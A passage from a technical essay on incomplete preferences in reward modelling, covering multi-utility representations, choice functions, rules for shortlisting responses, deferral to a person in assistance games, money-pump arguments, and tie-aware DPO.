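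They need not accept k. The judgements imply k only if some combination a·f + b·g pays no more than k in every state. For this to hold when Blue wins, b must be at least 1. For it to hold when Green wins, a must be at least 2b, and so at least 2. The combination then pays at least 4 when Red wins, but k pays only 1. The judgements don't imply the opposite gamble, (−1, 0, 1), either, because it loses when Red wins and no combination of f and g does.

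Probabilities give the same answer. Accepting f means thinking Red is more than half as likely to win as Green, and accepting g means thinking Green is more than half as likely as Blue. Someone who accepts both must therefore think Red is more than a quarter as likely as Blue, which is what accepting h means. Accepting k would mean thinking Red is more likely than Blue. The probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) for Red, Green and Blue both fit the stated judgements, but only the first supports k.

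Now suppose the person also accepts m = (−5, 0, 1). Someone could sell them 23 units of f, 11 of g and 10 of m, and they would lose 4 if Red wins and 1 otherwise. Each of the three judgements looks reasonable alone, but together they guarantee a loss. (Linear programming can find such combinations automatically.)

### Many utilities instead of one

Partial preferences also have a description in terms of utility, close to the one von Neumann and Morgenstern gave for complete preferences. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok published the standard theorem in 2004, and Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, restates and extends it. For a finite set of outcomes, write p ≿ q when lottery p is at least as good as lottery q. The theorem has three conditions:

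- Preorder: every lottery is at least as good as itself, and ≿ is transitive.
- Independence: p ≿ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≿ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: for any four lotteries, the values of α between 0 and 1 at which αp + (1 − α)q ≿ αr + (1 − α)s form a closed set. So if the comparison holds for values of α that approach a limit, it also holds at the limit.

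These conditions hold if and only if there is a non-empty set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≿ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the average of u under p. This is a multi-utility representation. Its conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's without completeness.

The theorem works because, under the three conditions, the differences p − q for which p ≿ q generate a closed convex cone. Such a cone is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function, which gives every difference in that half-space a value of at least zero. A difference is therefore in the cone exactly when all these functions give it a value of at least zero. Rescaling a function in U, adding a constant to it or including an average of two members changes no comparison. The preferences determine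 U apart from such changes and limits of them.

A scalar reward model is the special case where U contains only one function, so every pair is ranked. Adding a second function leaves some pair of lotteries unranked, unless the second function is constant or is the first function on another scale. With helpfulness and caution as the two functions, the rule gives the dominance ranking of the sleeping-tablet responses. The rule also distinguishes indifference, where every function gives two options equal values, from incomparability, where two functions rank them in opposite orders.

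The theorem does not hold for every set of outcomes. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok also prove a version for compact metric spaces, such as all sums of money between 0 and 100. Leonetti proves one for countably infinite sets, with continuity stated for sequences of lotteries. Leonetti also shows that when lotteries have finitely many possible results drawn from an uncountable set, some preferences meet these conditions but have no such representation. The theorem holds for texts, because there are only countably many finite strings of characters, and finitely many if their length is capped.

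In 1964 Aumann corrected the earlier theory of incomplete preferences because one of its theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preference, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

Truman Bewley studied incomplete preferences that come from uncertainty about the facts. In his model, a person has one utility function and a set of probabilities, and prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every probability in the set. The person who put the probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 is an example. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) combines this with the multi-utility form. With three utilities and four probability distributions, an option is preferred only if its expected utility is higher in all 12 combinations. The two sources of incompleteness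 are worth separating in annotation. If annotators cannot rank two medical answers because they don't know a drug's side effects, they can look them up, but facts alone may not help an annotator who cannot weigh helpfulness against caution.

### Lexicographic preferences

Without continuity, preferences can be lexicographic. Suppose someone always prefers the safer response and compares helpfulness only when two responses are equally safe. Let p be safe and helpful, q safe and unhelpful, and r unsafe. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom requires some gamble between p and r to be exactly as good as q. No such gamble exists here, because any chance of r makes the gamble worse than q, and without that chance the gamble is just p, which is better than q.

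A scalar reward can reproduce this ranking for single responses if the scores come in steps. If safety is a whole number and helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, giving safety a weight of 11 always puts it first. This fails for lotteries. A 1% chance of losing one point of safety lowers the expected reward by only 0.11, so one extra point of helpfulness outweighs it. With a larger weight, the same failure still occurs at smaller probabilities.

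Cones can represent such preferences because they may include part of their edge. Zaffalon and Miranda describe two people who both give heads a probability of 1/2, but only one of them accepts the gamble (−1, 1). Its average payoff is zero, so neither probability nor expected utility can distinguish the two people. Benavoli and colleagues propose lexicographic utilities for AI systems, so that no gain on a task could justify ignoring an instruction to shut down. They suggest giving a developer's system prompt the same priority over a user's requests. A complete lexicographic preference ranks every pair but still cannot be represented by a single real-valued reward, so a scalar reward model requires more than completeness.

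### When one of several options is better

Some judgements do not reduce to comparisons between pairs. De Cooman (2020), in *Coherent and Archimedean choice in general Banach spaces*, gives the example of a person who knows that a coin has two identical sides, but not whether they are heads or tails. Suppose the person is offered a bet on heads, (1, −2), and a bet on tails, (−2, 1). One of them is certain to win, so at least one is better than not betting, but the person cannot say which. A list of accepted gambles cannot record this judgement. Listing both bets commits the person to their sum, (−1, −1), a sure loss, and listing neither leaves out what they know about the coin.

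For each set of options, a choice function returns those that the person does not reject. It can therefore record that the person rejects "no bet" when u and v are both available, but not when only one of them is. Pairwise preferences cannot record this if an option is rejected only when some particular alternative is preferred to it.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane gave axioms for choice functions over lotteries. De Bock and De Cooman derive theirs from desirability. They call a set of gambles desirable if at least one of its members is acceptable, even if the person doesn't know which. A person rejects option u from a set when the differences v − u, for the options v in the set, form a desirable set. The axioms are:

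- The empty set is not desirable.
- Removing the zero gamble from a desirable set leaves a desirable set.
- If a gamble can win and cannot lose, the set containing only that gamble is desirable.
- Adding gambles to a desirable set leaves it desirable.
- If A and B are desirable, take every pair of one gamble from A and one from B, and form any positive combination of each pair. The set of all these combinations is desirable.

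The last axiom holds because A and B each contain an acceptable gamble and, whichever two these are, their combination is in the new set.

*Interpreting, axiomatising and representing coherent choice functions in terms of desirability* (De Bock and De Cooman, 2019) proves that every coherent choice function corresponds to a set of coherent preference orders, each of which may itself be incomplete. The person rejects an option if, under every order, some available option beats it. Choice functions can express more than pairwise preferences because the winning option may differ between orders, whereas a pairwise preference requires the same option to win under all of them. For the coin, one order ranks options as if heads were certain, and the other as if tails were. Pairwise preferences remain a special case, since *Lexicographic choice functions* (2017) confirms that rejecting only dominated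 options gives a coherent choice function.

An optional axiom, the mixing property, implies such judgements even when nobody states them. Suppose a user who may be a child or a doctor asks how vaccines work. A simple reply is worth 4 to a child and 0 to a doctor, a technical reply is worth 0 to a child and 4 to a doctor, and a middling reply is worth 1 to either. An annotator with no idea who is asking cannot rank the middling reply against either of the other two. But choosing between the simple and technical replies by a fair coin flip is worth 2 on average to either user, which beats the middling reply. Under the mixing property, an option that a person rejects stays rejected after they remove random mixtures of other available options. So the annotator must reject the middling reply even when only the three fixed replies are available. This seems right if the annotator would maximise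 expected value once they knew the odds. At least one of the other replies beats the middling one whatever the odds are, because the simple reply does so if the probability of a child is above 1/4 and the technical reply does so if that probability is below 3/4.

Partial preferences would let an annotator answer "this draft is not the best of the three" without being able to say which of the others is better. This answer requires less of the annotator than a pairwise preference, and a dataset of pairwise labels cannot record it.

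### Which axioms make sense for texts

The axioms assume that a person can add, multiply or mix the options, but nobody can add two replies to a medical question or double the difference between them.

| Requirement | Meaning for single texts | What would give it full meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No option is better than itself | unchanged | nothing |
| Transitivity | unchanged | nothing |
| Gains | only if some texts are better on anyone's values | agreed criteria, or a rule such as "the same text with an error corrected" |
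| Scaling and addition | none | scores on numerical scales |
| Independence and continuity | none | lotteries over texts |
| "At least one of these is better" | unchanged | nothing |

The two requirements that apply unchanged to pairs of texts are enough for a theory of coherence. De Cooman, Van Camp and De Bock (2023) replace gambles with arbitrary "things" in *The logic behind desirable sets of things, and its filter representation*. Their theory needs only a set of forbidden things and a closure operator, which is a rule that returns everything a set of judgements implies. The rule must keep the original judgements, never drop a conclusion when judgements are added, and add nothing when applied a second time.

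When the theory is applied to texts, each thing is a statement of the form "A is better than B". The closure operator adds every comparison that follows from a chain of others, and the forbidden statements are those of the form "A is better than A". A coherent set of statements is a partial order, and an incoherent one contains a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. The theory also covers judgements that at least one of several comparisons holds. For example, if at least one of A and B is better than C, and C is better than D, then at least one of A and B is better than D.

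Benavoli and colleagues also use path independence, another condition that needs no arithmetic. If the rejected responses from one batch are discarded and the rest are compared with a second batch, the result must be the same as judging both batches together. A system that shortlists responses in stages relies on this condition.

Multi-utility representations also exist for bare texts, but they add little. For any preorder on a finite set of texts, each text z defines a function u_z, where u_z(x) is 1 if x is at least as good as z and 0 otherwise. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x scores at least as high as y on every function. If x is not at least as good as y, it scores lower than y on u_y. The functions therefore reproduce the preorder exactly, but there may be as many of them as there are texts, and they don't determine how a new text compares with the others.

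Numerical scores allow more inference. Cailloux and Destercke describe a modest assumption called preferential independence, which says that if two options have the same value on some criterion, changing that shared value does not affect which is better. Someone who prefers (0, 0, 2) to (0, 4, 0) must then prefer (3, 0, 2) to (3, 4, 0), while (1, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 2) stay unranked. The stronger desirability axioms also imply that (3, 1, 4) beats (3, 5, 2), because the difference is again (0, −4, 2). This assumes that a point of helpfulness is worth the same whether a response is nearly useless or already excellent, which seems doubtful for most rating scales.

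The assumption is doubtful even for money, because someone may accept a small bet and refuse the same bet at a thousand times the stakes. Miranda and Zaffalon replace scaling and addition with a general closure operator. Their weakest example adds a gamble to the accepted set only if it pays at least as much in every state as one already accepted. In the race, that rule would not derive h from f and g. With weaker assumptions, we draw fewer unwarranted inferences but have to ask more questions about preferences.

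A language model assigns probabilities to its possible responses, which makes each policy a lottery over texts. Independence therefore has a clear meaning for policies, and any system that maximises an average reward assumes it. But annotators usually see single responses, so we cannot tell from ordinary comparison labels whether their preferences satisfy independence. Few annotators would have a considered view on whether a 70% chance of one reply and a 30% chance of another is better than a third reply for certain.

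Benavoli and colleagues encode options as vectors, as machine learning systems usually do with text. The vectors let a model extend judgements to similar responses. Some such help is necessary because transitivity alone yields very few new preferences from typical training data. If each prompt has only two responses and annotators compare them once, no two judgements share a response, so transitivity cannot link them. The vectors do not restore the addition axiom, because the sum of two vectors need not correspond to any text and the learned utilities may be nonlinear.

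## How should a system choose when no option is best?

A choice function may return several options, but the user who asks about a second sleeping tablet needs one reply. A system with partial preferences therefore needs a rule for shortlisting responses and a way to act when the shortlist has more than one.

### Four rules for a shortlist

Suppose the example also includes a response D, which scores 2 for helpfulness and 2.3 for caution. Each response's value is a weighted average of its two scores, with weight w on helpfulness, and the annotator has not ruled out any weight between 0 and 1.

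| Response | Scores | Lowest value | Highest value | Best when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 1) | 1 | 3 | never |
| A+ | (4, 2) | 2 | 4 | w is 1/4 or more |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | w is 1/4 or less |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | never |
| D | (2, 2.3) | 2 | 2.3 | never |

Four standard rules give four different shortlists:

- Maximality keeps every undominated option: A+, B and D.
- E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one utility: A+ and B.
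- Interval dominance rejects an option only if another option's lowest value is above its highest value. This removes only C. A stays, although A+ is better at every weight, because their ranges overlap.
- Worst-case choice takes the option with the highest lowest value. A+ and D tie at 2.

D is undominated because A+ is less cautious and B is less helpful. But D is never worth more than 2.3, and at every weight either A+ or B is worth at least 2.5. Like the middling reply about vaccines, D loses to one of the others whatever the weight is, so an annotator who has some exchange rate in mind, but can't state it, should drop D. An annotator with no exchange rate has less reason to, especially if they care most about the worst case. A response that scored (2.1, 2.3) would win outright under worst-case choice, and no weight would make it best either. (Worst-case choice assumes that a point of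 helpfulness and a point of caution are comparable in size.)

E-admissibility also depends on which utilities the designer lists. Benavoli and colleagues define it using only the listed utilities. If the list contains only helpfulness and caution, their definition would reject a response F that scored (3, 2.8), because A+ is more helpful and B is more cautious. But F would beat both on any weighted average that gives helpfulness between about 9% and 44% of the weight. Adding weighted averages to the list changes no pairwise preference, so two lists can represent the same preferences and still produce different shortlists. A designer who uses this rule should include every weighting that seems reasonable.

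### From a shortlist to a reply

People often choose in two stages, according to research that Benavoli and colleagues cite. They discard the options that are worse than some other option, then choose among the rest by a secondary criterion, often with some randomness. A system could do the same, for example by sending the shortest remaining reply. But if the secondary criterion is a fixed weighting of helpfulness and caution, with some weight on each, the first stage makes no difference. It never discards the reply with the highest weighted score, so a scalar reward model with those weights would have sent the same reply.

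Picking at random avoids choosing an exchange rate, but two users with the same question could get different advice about a second tablet. The system could instead ask for more information, which helps if the gap comes from missing facts, such as the dose or whether the user has been drinking. It could also hand the choice to a person. A user who knows how they weigh a clear answer against an extra warning can rank A+ and B even though the annotator could not.

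### A language model that commits only when one answer remains

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) apply interval dominance to factual questions in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*. They train five adapters (small add-ons to a language model) on the same data with different settings, and treat each adapter's probabilities as one reasonable estimate. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability across the adapters is above the highest probability of every other answer. Otherwise it returns all the answers it has not ruled out.

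Under interval dominance, for example, the system commits to an answer if the adapters give it between 50% and 70% and give no other answer more than 40%. But the rule can return several answers even when every adapter ranks the same one first. Suppose one adapter gives answer A 40% and answer B 10%, and spreads the rest thinly over many others, while another gives A 55% and B 45%. A's lowest probability, 40%, is below B's highest, 45%, so the system returns both. Maximality would keep only A, but it requires each adapter's full set of probabilities, whereas interval dominance requires only a range for each answer.

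Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On multiple-choice questions, the systems committed 73% to 91% of the time and were right in 89% to 98% of those cases. The sets they returned held 1.1 to 1.5 options on average. On open-ended questions about a passage, they committed 31% to 48% of the time. When the researchers swapped in the wrong passage, the rate fell to between 4% and 8%, with no change to the rule.

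Averaging the same five adapters ranks answers in nearly the same order, so the rule's main contribution is deciding how many to return. The researchers stress that this requires no tuned threshold, but they also derive a worst-case rule with an explicit penalty for error. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ and no answer 0, answering is worthwhile only when the lowest probability is at least κ/(1 + κ), which is 50% if κ is 1 and 90% if κ is 9. On almost every prompt, the threshold-free rule made the same decision as this one with κ = 1. It therefore behaves as if a wrong answer were penalized only as much as a right one is rewarded, which seems too lenient for medical advice.

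The adapters also share one underlying model, so they can all make the same mistake. They disagree about which answer is correct, not about how to weigh competing values. The same rule would work with reward functions in place of the adapters, but these experiments don't show how often such a system would commit.

### When deferring to a person pays

Benavoli and colleagues study deferral in an assistance game, where a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is. The game has three moves:

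- The person compares some options, and the robot estimates the person's utility from the comparisons.
- The robot finds a new option x that could replace the current option o. It can carry out x at once, leave o in place, or defer.
- If the robot defers, the person chooses between x and o.

The robot's payoff is the person's true utility. Suppose o is worth 0, and the robot thinks x is equally likely to be worth 2 or −1. Carrying out x is worth 0.5 on average, and leaving o in place is worth 0. Deferring is worth 1 on average, because the person accepts x only when it is worth 2. In general, deferring to someone who makes no errors yields the larger of the two utilities in every case, so its average is never less than that of carrying out x or leaving o in place.

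If the person picks the wrong option with probability q, deferring is worth 1 − 1.5q, so the robot should defer only if q is below 1/3. A robot that is already certain x is worth 2 gains nothing from asking and does worse whenever the person makes a mistake. Asking may also take time or effort, which reduces the value of deferring. With an error-free person, the robot in this example should defer only if that reduction is less than 0.5, and a robot with no uncertainty should never spend time or effort on asking.

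Benavoli and colleagues prove results for a person with one utility and then for a person with several:

| Person makes errors | Robot is uncertain | Deferring, with one utility | Deferring, with several utilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | as good as the best alternative | never dominated |
| No | Yes | always optimal | never dominated |
| Yes | No | never optimal | always dominated |
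| Yes | Yes | optimal if the robot's uncertainty outweighs the errors | depends on the case |

They also simulated 1,000 games with randomly drawn utility functions, in which the robot saw 30 noisy comparisons. A robot with only a single best estimate of the utility never deferred. Robots that also estimated their uncertainty did defer, with little difference between the three methods they used. This matters for ordinary reward models, which return a number with no measure of confidence. But each simulated person had a single utility function, so the result supports modelling uncertainty, not modelling incomplete preferences.

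### What incompleteness adds to uncertainty

The two right-hand columns of the table are nearly the same, and Benavoli and colleagues call the two sets of results essentially equivalent. So most of the case for deferring comes from uncertainty, and a robot can be uncertain about a single reward.

Incompleteness matters more for how the robot interprets the person's answers. A robot that assumes a single utility will treat reversals produced by forced choices as errors. The more errors it attributes to the person, the less reason it has to defer to them. Collecting more comparisons does not fix this, because the robot may become certain that A+ has a higher average utility than B and stop asking. A robot that can represent incomparability would learn that the person does not rank them.

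It is less clear what the second robot should do with this knowledge. In the version of the game with several utilities, the person keeps o unless x is better. Deferring on an incomparable pair therefore has the same result as doing nothing, and this can be costly. Suppose the robot knows that one of two cases holds, each equally likely:

| | Scores of o | Scores of x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |
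| Case 2 | (1, 3) | (4, 2) |
| Average | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |

In both cases x is better than o on one criterion and worse on the other, so the person would keep o. But carrying out x without asking is better on average on both criteria, so deferring is dominated even though the person makes no errors and the robot is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues say their results hold where one action is strictly better than the other, and "never dominated" should not be read as covering cases like this one.

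Philosophers call this opaque sweetening. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that a rational person who does not know which case holds must prefer x. Both options give a 50% chance of a more helpful reply and a 50% chance of a more cautious one, but x's replies are better: (4, 2) instead of (3, 1), and (2, 4) instead of (1, 3). The opposing principle, statewise maximality, permits keeping o because its outcome is not worse than x's in either case. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, a robot should sometimes act where a fully informed person would have left things as they were.

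### The money pump

A system that may choose freely between unranked options can make a series of acceptable choices and end up with a worse option than it started with. Suppose a system is revising a draft and accepts any new version that it does not rank below the current one. It replaces A+ with B, and then B with A. Both swaps are acceptable because it does not rank B against either A+ or A, but A is worse than A+. If someone profits from the swaps, they have a "money pump". Ruth Chang suggested this one in 1997.

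Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses pumps of this kind to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Applied to the three drafts, the argument has five premises:

- **Gaps survive small changes.** This is the pattern from the small-improvement test. Gustafsson treats some such insensitivity as part of what a gap is, because otherwise a gap would make no practical difference from indifference.
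- **Unranked options are permissible.** If the agent prefers neither of two options, it may choose either.
- **Only the future matters.** What is rational at each choice depends on what the agent can still get, and not on what it has already given up. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- **Paying for nothing is irrational.** A rational agent does not knowingly end up with A when it could have kept A+ for free.
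- **Rationality does not depend on luck.** If some preferences would force an irrational choice in any possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, however unlikely it is that anyone will set up the pump.

The weakest part of the argument is the word "force", because the agent's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. The agent could keep A+, or swap it for B and stop there.

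*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) replies that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it would refuse A, which is worse than A+. Thornley argues that this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which offers are coming and can predict its own later choices. The policy could conflict with the agent's preferences only if every option at a later choice were worse than something it had turned down, and an agent that looked ahead would avoid reaching such a choice.

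Thornley also rejects the common claim in AI safety that theorems show any agent will choose dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected-utility maximiser. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about exploitation, and the complete class theorem, which does cover dominated strategies, assumes complete preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so if the argument for completeness fails, those arguments lose support too.

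Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns the policy into a formal rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent may pick any plan that is still acceptable, unless another still-acceptable plan strictly dominated it earlier. Petersen proves that an agent who looks ahead with this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than one it could have had, and extends the result to decisions under uncertainty. Even a short-sighted agent is safe from pumps that force a loss when outcomes are certain, provided that no cycle of its "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference.

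Gustafsson's premise that only the future matters rules out policies like these. Suppose two agents both hold B, one of them having given up A+ to get it, and both are now offered A. Their futures are identical, but Thornley's policy requires the agent that gave up A+ to refuse and lets the other accept. Gustafsson maintains that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, and gives one meant to force the loss. It relies on a principle of precaution, under which an agent should avoid a situation where it might permissibly make itself worse off if going there cannot make it better off. On this principle, giving up A+ for B is already a mistake. That seems too strict, because the agent controls the later choice and can keep B.

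The premise about the future is more plausible as a principle of rationality than as a constraint on engineering. A philosopher may reasonably ask why an option that is gone should still matter, but a developer only needs a system that doesn't replace A+ with A through a series of revisions, and can get one by keeping a list of rejected drafts.

### What avoiding exploitation costs

The system's choices then depend on its history. Someone who sees only the current options cannot predict what the system will do, and the system loses its protection if it loses the list. An agent with a complete, transitive ranking doesn't need the list.

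The system's behaviour can also start to look like a complete ranking. Once it has turned down A+, it will always choose B over A, as if it preferred B. If it eventually turned down something better than one member of every unranked pair, an observer would no longer see any gaps in its preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it is less of a problem than it seems. A mule that cannot rank hay and water may pick the hay arbitrarily and then walk straight towards it. Its path is predictable even though it was free to pick the water. A commenter on Petersen's article objects that this only moves the trammelling to the start, because once the system has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences, and for many purposes its actions are what matter.

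Petersen's argument about the mule assumes that the agent knows which choices lie ahead. For an agent that faces unforeseen choices, Petersen proves limits on how far the gaps can close. One result applies when the options can be divided into classes, with options comparable within a class but never across classes. The agent then remains free to choose at least one option from each class. The sleeping-tablet responses can't be divided this way, because A and B are each comparable with C but not with each other. Most rankings by dominance probably have the same problem, since every other response dominates one that is bad enough.

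Another of Petersen's results does apply, at least when chance plays no part. The system remains free to choose among options that are mutually incomparable and that no other option beats. It could therefore still choose any of A+, B and D, however many of the five responses it had already turned down. Its history would rule out only dominated responses such as A.

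## How can incomparability be learned from comparisons?

The rules for shortlisting and deferring need a partial order or a set of utilities, which a system has to learn from annotators' labels. With ordinary preference labels, annotators must always pick a winner, so the labels don't record which pairs they would leave unranked. The smallest change is to add a "tie" label and keep one reward per response.

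### Adding ties to a scalar reward

Statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to ties more than fifty years ago. Let d be the reward difference r(y₁) − r(y₂). In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper reasoned that a judge cannot perceive a difference below some threshold α and declares a tie instead. Their model shifts the Bradley–Terry curve by that threshold:

P(y₁ wins) = σ(d − α), P(y₂ wins) = σ(−d − α), P(tie) = 1 − P(y₁ wins) − P(y₂ wins).

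In 1970 Roger Davidson started from two other requirements. The odds of y₁ beating y₂ should stay as they are in the Bradley–Terry model, and the probability of a tie should be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. This gives

P(y₁ wins) = e^(d/2) / D, P(y₂ wins) = e^(−d/2) / D, P(tie) = 2ν / D,

where D = e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν, and ν sets how common ties are. With α = 0 or ν = 0, ties disappear and the Bradley–Terry model returns. The table uses α = 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) and ν = 1, so that two equal responses tie half the time.

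| Reward difference | Rao–Kupper: better response wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: better response wins | Davidson: tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 39% | 47% |
| 2 | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

Both models are still in use. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), for example, applies them to rank language models.

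Developers who use DPO usually discard pairs of responses that are similar in quality. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept these pairs in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, and replaced the Bradley–Terry model in the DPO loss with each of the two tie models in turn. Training on a "win" label then increases the reward difference, as in ordinary DPO, and training on a "tie" label moves it towards zero.

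The translation experiment used 32 translations of each sentence, sampled from BLOOMZ-mt-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, and scored with BLEURT, an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Ordinary DPO has no tie label, so it had to treat one translation in each tied pair as the winner, and it did worse with the tied pairs than without them. The two new versions of DPO did about as well as ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the original model. The results for summarisation were similar.

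The new versions also recognised ties better than ordinary DPO. On new translation pairs, half of them tied, a policy trained by ordinary DPO on clear pairs identified 33% of the ties under the Rao–Kupper rule. The Rao–Kupper version identified 72%, but it was less accurate on clear pairs (about 75%, compared with 87%). Ordinary DPO tended to predict a near-certain win for one translation in a tied pair.

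The tied translations had nearly equal BLEURT scores, and the tied summaries had the smallest reward differences according to a model that Chen and colleagues had already trained with DPO. Every tied pair was therefore close on a single scale by construction, and none came from a person who could not decide. The experiments show that a scalar reward can learn indifference, but they do not test incomparability.

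*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) generalises the substitution, showing that any statistical model of choice can replace the Bradley–Terry model in a DPO-style loss. Its framework still gives each response a single reward.

### What a tie cannot represent

A threshold does better on the small-improvement test than equal rewards do. If A, B and A+ have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and an annotator answers "tie" whenever the difference is below 1.5, then B ties with both A and A+, while A+ still beats A.

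This solution fails if we add a response A− that scores (2, 0), so it is less helpful than A and carries no warning. A+ dominates A, A dominates A−, and B is unranked against all three. If a preference requires a score difference of at least α, then A+ must score at least 2α more than A−. But B must score less than α away from both, which is impossible. The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models are noisy versions of the same rule. In both, a tie is the most likely answer only when the scores differ by less than some threshold, and a win is most likely above it, so neither can predict this annotator's usual answer to every pair.

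A second problem is that the Rao–Kupper model in the table predicts fewer ties when larger stakes widen the difference in reward. Suppose the reward gives helpfulness 60% of the weight and caution 40%. A then beats B by 0.4, and the model predicts a tie 49% of the time. If every score were ten times as large, the difference would be 4 and the model would predict a tie only 5% of the time. But someone who has not settled how to weigh helpfulness against caution would not find the larger trade-off any easier.

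In both models the probability of a tie depends only on the reward difference, so the same tie label covers two responses that say the same thing in different words and two that differ sharply on both criteria. Slightly improving one response would break the first tie but not the second.

### Dropping transitivity instead of completeness

Some preference models score pairs of responses instead of giving each response its own reward. A neural network takes two responses, x and y, and returns a number U(x, y). The model predicts that people prefer y to x with probability σ(U(x, y)). Unlike a scalar reward, such a model can represent cycles, in which people usually prefer y to x, z to y and x to z.

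Training a policy on such a model needs a new target, because there may be no response that beats all the others. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) compares two targets. In Nash learning from human feedback, two policies play a game in which each policy's score rises when people prefer its response and falls as it drifts from the original model. The paper proposes a simpler process, which starts with a response x from the original model and draws a replacement y with probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(U(x, y)), so responses that people prefer to x are more likely to replace it. Repeating this step leads to a stable distribution of responses. If U(x, y) is just r(y) − r(x), both methods give the same policy as RLHF.

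These models give up transitivity but keep completeness, because they still assign a preference probability to every pair. A probability of 50% could mean that everyone finds the two responses equally good, that nobody can compare them, or that half the annotators strongly prefer one response and half strongly prefer the other.

### Abstaining when the learner is unsure

A ranking system can also leave a pair unranked when its confidence is low. Weiwei Cheng, Eyke Hüllermeier and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2010. It trains several rankers and places one option above another only if the share of rankers voting for that order exceeds a threshold. The votes can form a cycle. If three rankers produce the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of them put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Any threshold below 2/3 would accept all three comparisons.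 The method therefore finds the lowest threshold that avoids cycles, then adds any comparisons that transitivity requires.

Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, avoid the repair by taking the pairwise probabilities from a single distribution over complete rankings. For two standard families of distributions, they prove that every threshold from 1/2 upwards gives a partial order. One of these is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to full rankings and gives the same probabilities for pairs. The result holds for this model because reward differences add. For example, a threshold of 73% corresponds to a reward difference of about 1. If A is more than 1 above B and B is more than 1 above C, then A is more than 2 above C, so the preference for A over C also passes the threshold.

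This also means the Plackett–Luce version is a threshold on a scalar reward, so it fails on the chain A+, A, A− for the same reason as the tie models. Voting can handle the chain if the system ranks a pair only when the rankers are unanimous. Each ranker then acts as one utility function in a multi-utility representation, and the resulting ranking is always transitive.

"Incomparable" here means that the learner abstains from ranking a pair, not that the annotator can't compare it. The training labels are ordinary preferences, and the method assumes that each case has a complete true ranking. The learner abstains to make fewer mistakes on the pairs it does rank. In the experiments, the 2011 method offered a wider range of trade-offs between ranking more pairs and ranking them more accurately, and it was often more accurate too. More training data should let the learner rank many of the pairs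 it leaves out, but it would not fill gaps in the annotator's own preferences.

### Learning several utilities from choices

Choice functions are a more direct way to observe incomparability. An annotator sees a set of options and can keep more than one, and the learner looks for several utilities that explain the annotator's choices. In the simplest version, the annotator keeps exactly the options that no other option in the set dominates.

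Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Learning Choice Functions via Pareto-Embeddings*, train a neural network to give each option a position in a space with several dimensions, each of which acts as a utility. The loss has two main parts:

- For each option the annotator kept, it penalises any other option that dominates it or comes close to doing so.
- For each option the annotator rejected, it finds the option nearest to dominating it, and adds a penalty for every dimension on which that option is not yet better by at least 1.

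If an annotator keeps A+ and B from the set A, A+, B and C, using the helpfulness and caution scores directly as positions makes both parts of the loss zero. Two smaller terms keep similar options close together and positions near zero.

They tested this on 14 synthetic problems, most with 40,960 sets of ten options. The score was the average of two rates: how often the network kept an option it should have kept, and how often it rejected one it should have rejected. Random selection scores 50%. The network beat that on every problem and exceeded 90% on five. It used only two dimensions, even though some problems had five underlying objectives.

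Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023), in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes*, replace the network with a probabilistic model. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which similar options tend to have similar utilities. It also shows how uncertain each learned utility is. To connect utilities to choices, they define the probability that x beats y on every utility at once:

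w(x, y) = Φ((u₁(x) − u₁(y)) / s) × … × Φ((u_d(x) − u_d(y)) / s),

where d is now the number of utilities and s is the amount of noise in the annotator's judgement. When the set contains only x and y, the annotator keeps x alone with probability w(x, y), keeps y alone with probability w(y, x), and keeps both with probability

1 − w(x, y) − w(y, x).

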